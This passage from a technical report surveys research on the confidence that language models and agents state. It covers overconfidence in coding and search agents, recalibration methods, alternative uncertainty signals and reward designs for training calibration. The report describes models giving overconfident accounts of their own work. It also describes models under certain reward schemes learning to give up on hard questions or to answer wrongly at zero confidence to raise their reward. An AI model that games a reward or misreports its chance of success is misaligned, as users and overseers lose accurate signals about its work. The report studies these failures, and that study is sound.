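Seeing the finished work did not make the reviewers better at telling success from failure. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it expected the exact name of a setting to be hard to find. The reviewer of the finished change thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the change failed. With only 22 to 35 successes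 per model, the differences in AUROC could easily be chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. This improved calibration without making the estimates better at distinguishing successes from failures. Three quarters of the way through, GPT-5.2 Codex had an ECE of 0.19, its lowest at any stage, because its average estimate had dropped closer to its success rate, but its AUROC was 0.53.

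Instructing the models to look for bugs cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successful changes (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). A user with a record of outcomes could get the same effect more easily by recalibrating the ordinary estimates. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. A larger drop on failures would help a user find bad work, but neither model's result was statistically significant.

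The cost of a review also rose from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. The extra work clearly helped in one case, a one-line change that added a field to a list. The ordinary reviewer gave the change 85%, but the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and gave it 25%.

Even the bug-hunting estimates were worse than a constant estimate would have been. If each reviewer had always stated the model's overall success rate, the Brier scores would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The actual scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

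A reviewer built on a different model may not solve the problem. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own changes and each other's. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own changes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both were more confident in GPT's changes, so the results don't show that each model favours its own work.

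In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection. After every tool call, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that reason at length before acting gave no better estimates than the others.

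The Sonnet models' confidence was most informative early in a task. It first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which improved their AUROC, and then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which brought AUROC below its starting point. Several of these models recovered much of the lost AUROC when they reviewed their submitted answers. A hospital using such an agent should therefore ask for its confidence in a separate request after the work is finished, rather than rely on the last figure it gave while working.

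Claude's confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The difference may come from whether the agent itself or a separate observer made the estimate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has committed to, while a separate observer has no such commitment. But the two studies also used different Claude models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

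### Does stated confidence beat counting the steps?

Agents tend to take more steps on tasks they fail, so the number of steps taken so far helps predict whether a task will succeed. At each step, Lin and colleagues asked the agent for the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared this forecast with a baseline, a simple formula that used only the step number and was fitted to other runs.

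| AUROC over all steps | Stated confidence | Step number only |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence predicted success slightly better than counting steps on HotpotQA, but the difference could be chance. On the household tasks, counting steps was a much better predictor, and Llama's confidence was higher on runs that failed. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions in August 2026, its confidence clearly ranked runs better than the step number did. Most of its runs were so short that the step number gave almost no information. Gemini was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.25 against 0.13.

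These comparisons are somewhat biased against stated confidence because they pool forecasts from different points in a run, and long runs, which mostly fail, contribute the most forecasts. The step number can't rank runs compared at the same point, such as step 10, but stated confidence might. The results show that stated confidence is a poor substitute for the step number, but a user can use both.

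A user who waits for the finished answer can also use the total number of steps to judge whether it is right. Qwen2.5-32B got 77% of HotpotQA questions right when it finished in three steps and 13% when it reached the limit of six. Lin and colleagues rightly exclude the step total from the baseline, because it is unknown until the agent finishes. When a user is deciding whether an expert should check a finished answer, the total is already available and may be quite informative. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that predictors that use more of the trajectory or the model's activations can do better than token probabilities.

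In all four of these experiments, the agents were overconfident late in the run, whether or not they were overconfident at the start. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The ECE across all steps was only 0.125, which hides this change. Recalibrating every step with the same rule reduced the ECE to 0.03 but barely changed the late overconfidence.

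### The final number after a long search

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Last Step Matters*. They tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on three sets of hard questions. The agents could search the web and open pages, and they stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through the longer runs, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60. At the final step, the average was 0.85, and the AUROC was at least 0.74 for every model on every set of questions.

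Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs. Confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to whether the agent's final answer is right. After the agent's last change of direction, the link between confidence and success grew steadily stronger. Agents change direction less often in command-line tasks, where earlier actions alter files and are harder to undo. The halfway AUROC was higher in those tasks, between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

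These results fit those of Lin and colleagues, who mostly measured confidence before the agents had finished. They are harder to reconcile with the AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished software, because the command-line agents, which also did software work, reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The main reason for the difference may be that the command-line agents had run commands and seen the results, while the separate reviewers could only read the files. The models and tasks differed too. Agents can also check candidate answers to BrowseComp questions against the clues. For example, one question requires finding a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador.

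The agents' final confidence ranked their answers well but was too high. It averaged 65%, although the agents failed on about 62% of tasks, and ECE was 0.34. Flagging every answer with confidence below 90% would have caught 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. These averages imply that roughly a third of the answers at 90% or above were also wrong. Low confidence was therefore a more reliable sign of an error than high confidence was of a correct answer.

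### How far this carries over to professional work

Much professional classification resembles the search tasks more than the software tasks. An agent that assigns a tariff code or decides whether a precedent applies has to find and interpret documents, and no program reports an error if the agent misreads one, so overconfidence after search is the more relevant warning. The comparison is imperfect because the factual questions in these studies have short, settled answers, while two customs officers may read the same rulings and still disagree about a code.

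The software results matter most for agents that review finished work. An agent that reads a legal memo and rates the chance that the memo is right is much like the reviewers who could read a software change but not run it. It sees a coherent argument, but coherence was a poor guide to whether the software worked. Asking the agent to look for faults is worth trying, but the test should measure whether its confidence falls more on bad memos than on good ones.

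The high AUROCs for final confidence are most likely to carry over to expert judgements that an agent can settle by finding a fact. For instance, an agent choosing the occupational code for a company's director has good reason to be more confident if it has found the company's size than if it hasn't. No such fact can settle whether a teacher's message shows "Tiered Scaffolding", and more searching may make the agent more confident without making it more accurate.

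Few studies directly test agents on professional classification, and the best one doesn't use stated confidence. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that orders tests and chooses a diagnosis. At each step, a decision model assigns a probability to every option, and fixed rules turn these probabilities into actions. The agent matched the recorded diagnosis in 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions, which covered 12 diseases.

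Its confidence separated easy cases from hard ones very well. The most confident 49% of diagnoses were 98.5% accurate, or about four errors in 269 patients. The overall accuracy implies that the rest were about 75% accurate. Bao and colleagues traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report, so one misleading piece of evidence could still lead to a confident wrong diagnosis.

The agent's probabilities also changed as it received new evidence. For a patient whose gallbladder had already been removed, it first gave gallbladder inflammation a probability of 0.89 and the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and to 0.96 after a chest scan. The whole process takes about two seconds, so a clinician can remove a result and run the case again to see how much that result mattered.

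We can't apply these figures to an agent that writes "90% confident" at the end of its report. The ordinary language-model agents in the same study were about as accurate or slightly better, at 86% to 92%, but their confidence score was the agreement among five separate runs. All the cases came from one hospital, and they were somewhat artificial because every patient had one of the 12 diseases.

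*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) asked agents to state their confidence in each provisional and final diagnosis in a simulated case. Its scoring makes the results hard to use for deferral. One score rescales the confidences in a case to add up to 1, which hides whether they were all too high. Another comparison averages the confidence over every diagnosis on the agent's list, although a doctor would mainly want to know whether to trust the top one.

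*Legal Research Bench* (2026) already provides suitable material for a better test. It gives agents 413 expert-written questions on US law and tools for searching the web and case law, and it counts an answer as right only if the authorities cited also pass a check. A tester could ask each agent for the chance that its answer will meet that standard, then count the successes in each confidence band. With little extra work, the tester could also record the number of steps and the agent's confidence after its last search, to see whether the final number improves on predictions made from those two alone.

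## Correcting or replacing the stated number

A hospital whose system states 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time can use its own records to correct the number. This recalibration doesn't change the model's weights and needs only some labelled cases and a simple rule. It brings the stated percentages in line with actual accuracy, but it doesn't help much when confidence is a poor guide to which answers are more likely to be right, as it is for this hospital. The hospital needs another signal, such as how often the system gives the same answer when it rereads a scan.

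### Recalibrating the hospital's system

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect and mark answers as for any test of stated confidence, and set some patients aside at random for step 3.
2. Fit a rule on the remaining scans that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy.
3. Apply the rule to the patients set aside and compute the scores again.
4. Install the rule between the parser and the radiologist's screen, and refit it when the model, prompt or mix of patients changes.

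The simplest rule replaces each stated number with the accuracy of its band. On the 1,000 scans in the earlier test, 95% becomes 85%, 85% becomes 75%, and 60% stays at 60%. ECE falls from 0.09 to zero, and the Brier score improves from 0.166 to 0.157.

The ECE of zero is guaranteed, because the hospital scores the rule on the same scans whose accuracies the rule copies. On 1,000 fresh scans of the same kind, chance differences between the two samples would leave an ECE of roughly 0.02. If the hospital fitted the rule on 500 of its scans and tested it on the other 500, it should expect an ECE of about 0.03. The improvement in the Brier score is more reliable, because fitting errors would add less than 0.001 to the score on average.

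A hospital with few labelled scans can divide them into five parts, fit the rule on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested every part. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* used this method for coding agents. All images from one patient should stay in the same part.

### Four kinds of rule

The rule used above is banding, also called histogram binning. It makes no assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy, but every band needs its own data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten cases per band. Ten is very few, because 8 right answers out of 10 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 94%.

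Isotonic regression merges neighbouring confidence levels, as Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed for calibration plots. Suppose a small sample has 7 of 10 answers right at 60% confidence and 20 of 30 right at 85%. The higher confidence level has the lower accuracy, so the method pools the two and gives both 27 out of 40, or 67.5%. The method can produce extreme values when a level contains only a few cases, all of them right. *Pinocchio* (2026) limits the method's output for stated confidence to between 1% and 99%.

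Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. If *c* is the stated confidence, the corrected confidence is

$$\hat c=\sigma\big(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logit turns 50% into zero and stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. Multiplying by *a* controls how far apart the corrected values are, adding *b* shifts them all up or down, and σ converts the result back into a probability. For the hospital, the best fit is about *a* = 0.525 and *b* = 0.19. A stated 95% has a logit of 2.94, which becomes 0.525 × 2.94 + 0.19 = 1.74, and σ converts that to 85%.

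Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, *T*:

$$\hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A *T* above 1 pulls the stated numbers towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 pushes them away from it. The best *T* for the hospital is about 1.67. *T* is unrelated to a model's sampling temperature.

| | As stated | Banding or isotonic | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
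| Highest band | 95% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Middle band | 85% | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| Lowest band | 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| ECE on the same scans | 0.090 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| AUROC | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

Temperature scaling can't lower the two higher numbers without also lowering the 60%, which was already right. It fails badly when a model states more than 50% on everything but is usually wrong, because no value of *T* can move a number across 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that ECE then stays above 0.5 minus the model's accuracy. The smallest model in the study was right on 22% of a set of questions built around common misconceptions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature left an ECE of 0.283,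 while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

Both formulas have trouble with a stated confidence of 100%, because its logit is infinite. Some models give 100% on most questions, so this comes up often. The hospital can treat 100% as 99%, or use the confidence itself instead of its logit in the Platt formula, as *Pinocchio* does.

### How many cases a rule needs

Shen fitted each rule on 200 labelled questions for eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then tested it on fresh questions from the same set. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and question set. In the other, which was already well calibrated, it raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.033. A rule fitted on 200 cases has some error of its own, so a hospital whose system is already close to calibrated may do better not to correct its stated confidence.

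Fewer cases can be enough to correct a large error. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found substantial improvements with 50 labelled maths answers, although it corrected token probabilities, not stated confidence. Easier question sets needed more labelled answers, because a small sample from an accurate model contains few wrong ones. A system that is right 95% of the time would get only two or three of 50 answers wrong.

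With limited data, Platt scaling is probably the best default. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared all four rules on the stated confidence of small models, fitting each on half the answers and testing it on the rest. Platt scaling had the lowest ECE in three of four comparisons and was close behind temperature scaling in the fourth. Banding made one result worse, raising ECE from 0.176 to 0.232. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also got its best results from Platt scaling. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) gives a likely reason: banding and isotonic regression have more values to estimate, so they tend to fit the noise in a small sample.

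Isotonic regression did better in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. In Shen's tests its ECE was close to that of Platt scaling, but it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to 5, and in the worst cases to one, which leaves a hospital few places to set a cut-off. Banding is a good choice when a model repeats a few numbers and the hospital has hundreds of cases for each number.

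More data can't make up for fitting the rule on the wrong model. On 14 of Shen's combinations, a single temperature for all models and both question sets gave an average ECE of 0.157. A separate temperature for each question set lowered this only to 0.155, but a separate temperature for each model on each set lowered it to 0.072. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, an isotonic rule fitted on a Qwen model raised a Llama model's ECE by 0.46 on the same school maths questions.

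### Why the ranking stays the same

Recalibration left the hospital's AUROC at 0.615 because AUROC depends only on which of two answers has the higher confidence, and recalibration never changes that order. It also doesn't help the radiologist find errors, because the 600 answers now marked 85% are the same ones the system had marked 95%, with the same 90 errors.

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as *a* is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change AUROC slightly, but it never puts a lower-ranked answer above a higher one. A model whose confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can therefore have a very low ECE after correction. Google's Gemma 3 1B got about a quarter of Shen's science questions right, and Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but its AUROC was 0.516, close to the chance level of 0.5. Platt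 scaling could likewise lower the coding agents' inflated estimates to match their success rates without making those estimates any better at identifying failures.

A rule can improve the ranking if it uses something besides the stated confidence. Suppose again that the hospital's 500 "no tumour" answers at 95% are 92% accurate and its 100 "tumour" answers only 50%. With separate rules for the two labels, the "tumour" answers would drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and AUROC would rise from 0.615 to about 0.73. The hospital already has this information, so it should try separate rules before collecting a more elaborate signal. *Pinocchio* tests another easily obtained signal, the length of the response, by combining it with stated confidence in a logistic formula.

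### What the other signals require

| Signal | Procedure | Extra cost per case | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated answers | Ask the same question several times and take the share that gave the most common answer | One full call per repeat, often 5 to 20 | Text replies |
| Agreement among models | Ask several models and take the share that gave the most common answer | One call per model | Text replies from each model |
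| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Probability of "True" | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of that token | One short call | Token probabilities |
| Probe | Apply a formula, fitted on labelled answers, to the model's activations | Very little | The model's internals |
| Trajectory predictor | Apply a formula, fitted on labelled runs, to measurements from each step | Very little | A log of the run, usually with token probabilities |

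Probes and trajectory predictors need labelled cases to produce a number. The other four methods don't, but their outputs still need recalibration before use as probabilities.

### Asking the same model again

Repeated answers are useful because a model that is guessing will often guess differently next time. Each repeat must be a fresh request with some randomness in the output. Free-text answers also need to be grouped by meaning, so that "glioma" and "a glial tumour" count as the same answer.

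*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) compared the agreement among a model's repeated answers with its stated confidence. Four models each answered 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine 20 times, stating their confidence each time. Each case included images, a short history and five possible answers.

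The study also tested a hybrid score, which multiplies the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. The answer with the highest score is kept, along with its score. If 12 of 20 runs choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. If the other 8 choose B with an average confidence of 90%, B scores 0.4 × 90 = 36, so the final answer is A with a score of 48.

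| Model | AUROC: one stated confidence | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: hybrid | Brier: one stated confidence | Brier: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.229 | 0.163 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.230 | 0.185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.339 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.459 | 0.368 |

Repetition helped Gemini most. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, but agreement among its repeated answers separated them well. For Claude, the confidence stated with a single answer separated right from wrong at least as well as any score computed from 20 answers. The comparison is slightly uneven because the single-answer confidence was tested on Claude's first answer and the 20-answer scores on its majority answer, which was right more often (55% against 49%). That gain in accuracy was the clearest benefit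 of repetition for Claude.

Han and colleagues recommend the hybrid score as the most reliable measure they tested. But its AUROC was at most about 0.05 higher than that of plain agreement, and with 94 cases the margins of error were around 0.1. They also acknowledge that they devised the score after seeing the data. Part of its better calibration is automatic, because these models were overconfident and multiplying two fractions gives a number no higher than either. Recalibration would also have lowered the numbers. The hybrid's Brier score was clearly better than that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy only for Gemini (0.163 against about 0.200) and GPT-5 (0.185 against about 0.217). A single stated confidence scored worse than such a constant for all four models.

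Han and colleagues judged that about ten repeats were enough for stable results. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens to answer a case once. They added up the individual calls and found that ten answers took almost 16 minutes and 64,000 tokens. Running the calls at the same time would shorten the wait but use the same number of tokens.

### When models agree and are wrong

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal guesses, but not a mistake it makes every time. Ding (July 2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how common such mistakes are. For the study, 53 people on a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 answers per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option science problems, and from a mathematics competition.

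In 77% of GPT-4.1's runs on GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer in those runs was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had similar overall accuracy but reached 80% agreement less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time. A hospital that switched to a more consistent model might see agreement rise without accuracy improving.

Each participant wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), which reanalyses the data, warns that the different prompts mean the pooled answers are not simple repeats. Ding therefore reran 48 of the questions with a single prompt and recorded the model versions. GPT-4.1's answers again matched each other more often than mini's did, and the two models had exactly the same accuracy.

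Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the four options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions, and mini's on 35%. Anyone who uses agreement on multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options between repeats, so that a preference for one position isn't mistaken for certainty.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, so asking a second company's model may not catch an error. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about 5 such matches, given how often each model picks each letter. The overlap with GPT-4.1 was clear for the two smaller Claude models, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 (6 of 12) could be due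 to chance.

GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions. For Sonnet, this means between 34% and 45% of the shared answers were wrong. That is lower than GPT-4.1's overall error rate of about half, but still much too high to justify skipping an expert's check. The overlap may come from similar training data or common misconceptions. On a few questions, the answer key may also be wrong and the models' shared answer right.

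Agreement can still be much better than stated confidence at predicting accuracy. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, and compared the answers with published causal diagrams from medicine, ecology and industry. It measured agreement across models and across five prompts given to one model. For the five larger models, average AUROC was 0.77 for agreement across prompts, 0.70 for agreement across models, 0.58 for token probability and 0.45 for stated confidence.

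Kumar and colleagues report that the differences were not statistically significant. Their test compared only six diagrams, and after correction for six comparisons its smallest possible *p*-value was 0.19, so no difference could have reached significance. Stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.320, worse than the 0.206 that always stating 100% would have scored, so many right answers must have had low confidence. Most right answers here were "no", and the models may have given low numbers to mean that a causal link was unlikely, as GPT-4o did with wrist fractures. A hospital should rule out that misunderstanding before it replaces stated confidence with a more expensive method.

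### Token probabilities

Where a service releases token probabilities, the hospital can compute a confidence score with no further calls to the model. The usual score is a geometric mean, which stops long answers from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*, it is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

When a model reasons before it answers, the choice of which tokens to average over matters a great deal. Once the model has reasoned its way to a conclusion, right or wrong, it is nearly certain to give that conclusion as its final answer. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer alone in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on school maths, the ECE was 0.05 with the whole response and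 0.17 with the answer alone. Many commercial services hide the model's reasoning, so their users can't average over the whole response.

The probability of "True" gives the model a chance to check its finished answer. The software asks whether the answer is true or false and computes

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

Adding this question to the end of the original response gave similar calibration and cut the number of tokens processed by 88%, because the model didn't have to process everything again. In Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions, agreement, stated confidence and the probability of "True" all correlated weakly with correctness, between 0.19 and 0.31. The margins of error were too wide to tell which was the best predictor.

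### Probes on internal states

To build a probe, the tester saves the model's activations on labelled cases and fits the formula to them. Applying the probe to a new case takes one multiplication and one addition per activation. The hospital can use a probe only if it runs the model itself or has a provider willing to compute the score.

Radharapu and colleagues tested probes on models that judge which of two answers is better. They drew their training cases from about 23,000 labelled comparisons. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, ECE on questions with a correct answer was 0.03 for the probe, 0.13 for stated confidence and 0.21 for agreement over ten runs. The probe needed about a tenth of the computation that repeated runs did.

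Most of that advantage comes from correcting the overall level of the numbers. The probe was trained on thousands of known outcomes, while the stated confidence was left unadjusted. A fairer test would have recalibrated the stated confidence on the same outcomes. On a separate, harder test, the probe was only slightly better than stated confidence at finding errors, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.02 lower to 0.06 higher across seven judges. On an easier test, where the judges were usually right, the probe's numbers were too low. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the ECE was 0.11 with the probe and 0.03 with stated confidence.

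Probes have been more useful for agents. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tested three coding models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks. One probe averaged the model's activations at the end of each action, condensed them to 64 numbers and predicted whether the task would succeed. For the largest model on database tasks, its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.62 for recalibrated token probability. Probes had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and task, though the study didn't include stated confidence. They didn't always have the lowest ECE. In one combination, recalibration made token probability nearly constant, which gave it an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52.

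### Predictors built from an agent's trajectory

A trajectory predictor estimates an agent's chance of success from the record of what it did. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 measurements from the token probabilities at each step. These cover how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic formula weights the measurements and converts their sum into this estimate. A shorter version drops the measurements that add little.

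| | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam: ECE | Humanity's Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Trajectory predictor (short version) | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On GPQA, temperature scaling alone accounted for most of the improvement in ECE. Using the trajectory raised AUROC from about 0.61 to 0.71, which no order-preserving correction could have done. On Humanity's Last Exam, the large fall in ECE is less useful than it looks. Temperature scaling did badly there because the agent nearly always failed and the method can't lower stated confidence below 50%. The published scores imply that the agent succeeded roughly 10% of the time, and always stating 10% would have given a Brier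 score of about 0.09, which is what the predictor achieved.

The method suits organisations with few labelled runs. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, the simple formula was more accurate and more stable than neural networks trained on the same data. The labels have some error, because the model that marked the agents' answers agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

A predictor trained on one kind of task can fail on another. Zhang and colleagues trained one on simple factual questions. On questions that combine several facts, it worked as well as a predictor trained on those questions, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.30, three times that of a predictor trained on GPQA. Another predictor, trained on seven sets of tasks together, was tested on an eighth, a set of tasks for general assistants. It was better calibrated there than a predictor trained on that set, with an ECE of 0.118 against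 0.142. But it was worse at telling successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69, so a hospital that wants to find its agent's failures would still do better to label a few hundred of its own runs.

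## Training models to state better-calibrated confidence

Training changes the model so that it states better confidence numbers itself, rather than having them corrected afterwards by recalibration. It can in principle improve how well the numbers rank answers by their chance of being correct, as well as how high or low the numbers are overall. It requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to train them, and usually thousands of cases with known outcomes.

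Most recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, a program gives every response a score called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Whether the model learns anything useful about its own confidence depends on how the confidence it states affects the reward.

### Why a reward for correctness doesn't teach doubt

When developers train models to reason, they commonly give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's expected reward is then its chance of being right, whatever confidence it states. A model that is right one time in five averages 0.2 whether it states 20% or 99% confidence. Answering "I don't know" also gets 0, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance and is usually better.

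In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy on these questions from 40% to 63%, which brought it closer to the model's high stated confidence. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both settings, the trained model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.50).

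### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². The expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

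The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. With *p* = 0.8, the average reward is 0.64 if the model states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. A model that states its true chance receives an average reward of *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
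|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the trained model did only slightly better than the second model, which had learned from the same kind of outcomes, but its ranking generalized much better to other questions. The ECE on those questions was still high, at 0.21.

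The model trained with the penalty also wrote a short analysis of its own uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this analysis accounts for little of the gain. Asking the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

### When giving up pays

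Training a model with a Brier penalty and no reward for correctness can teach it to give wrong answers, because a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on every set of questions.

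Keeping the correctness reward but doubling the penalty causes a subtler failure. If the model states its true chance of being correct, *p*, as its confidence, its average reward for attempting a question is *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with HotpotQA, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21% under the correctness-only reward to 10%, and on the easiest from 63% to 53%. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The doubled penalty did no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another.

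Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot found that search made agents more confident in wrong answers, worried that even the plain version leaves too little reason to be right. A right answer stated at 0% earns 1 − 1 = 0, exactly what a wrong answer stated at 0% earns. Their "margin-separated" reward guarantees a gap of at least 1 between any right answer and any wrong one:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] -\beta_2q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

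The positive weights β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> set how strongly the reward depends on confidence in each case. To find the confidence that earns most, differentiate the expected reward with respect to *q* and set the result to zero:

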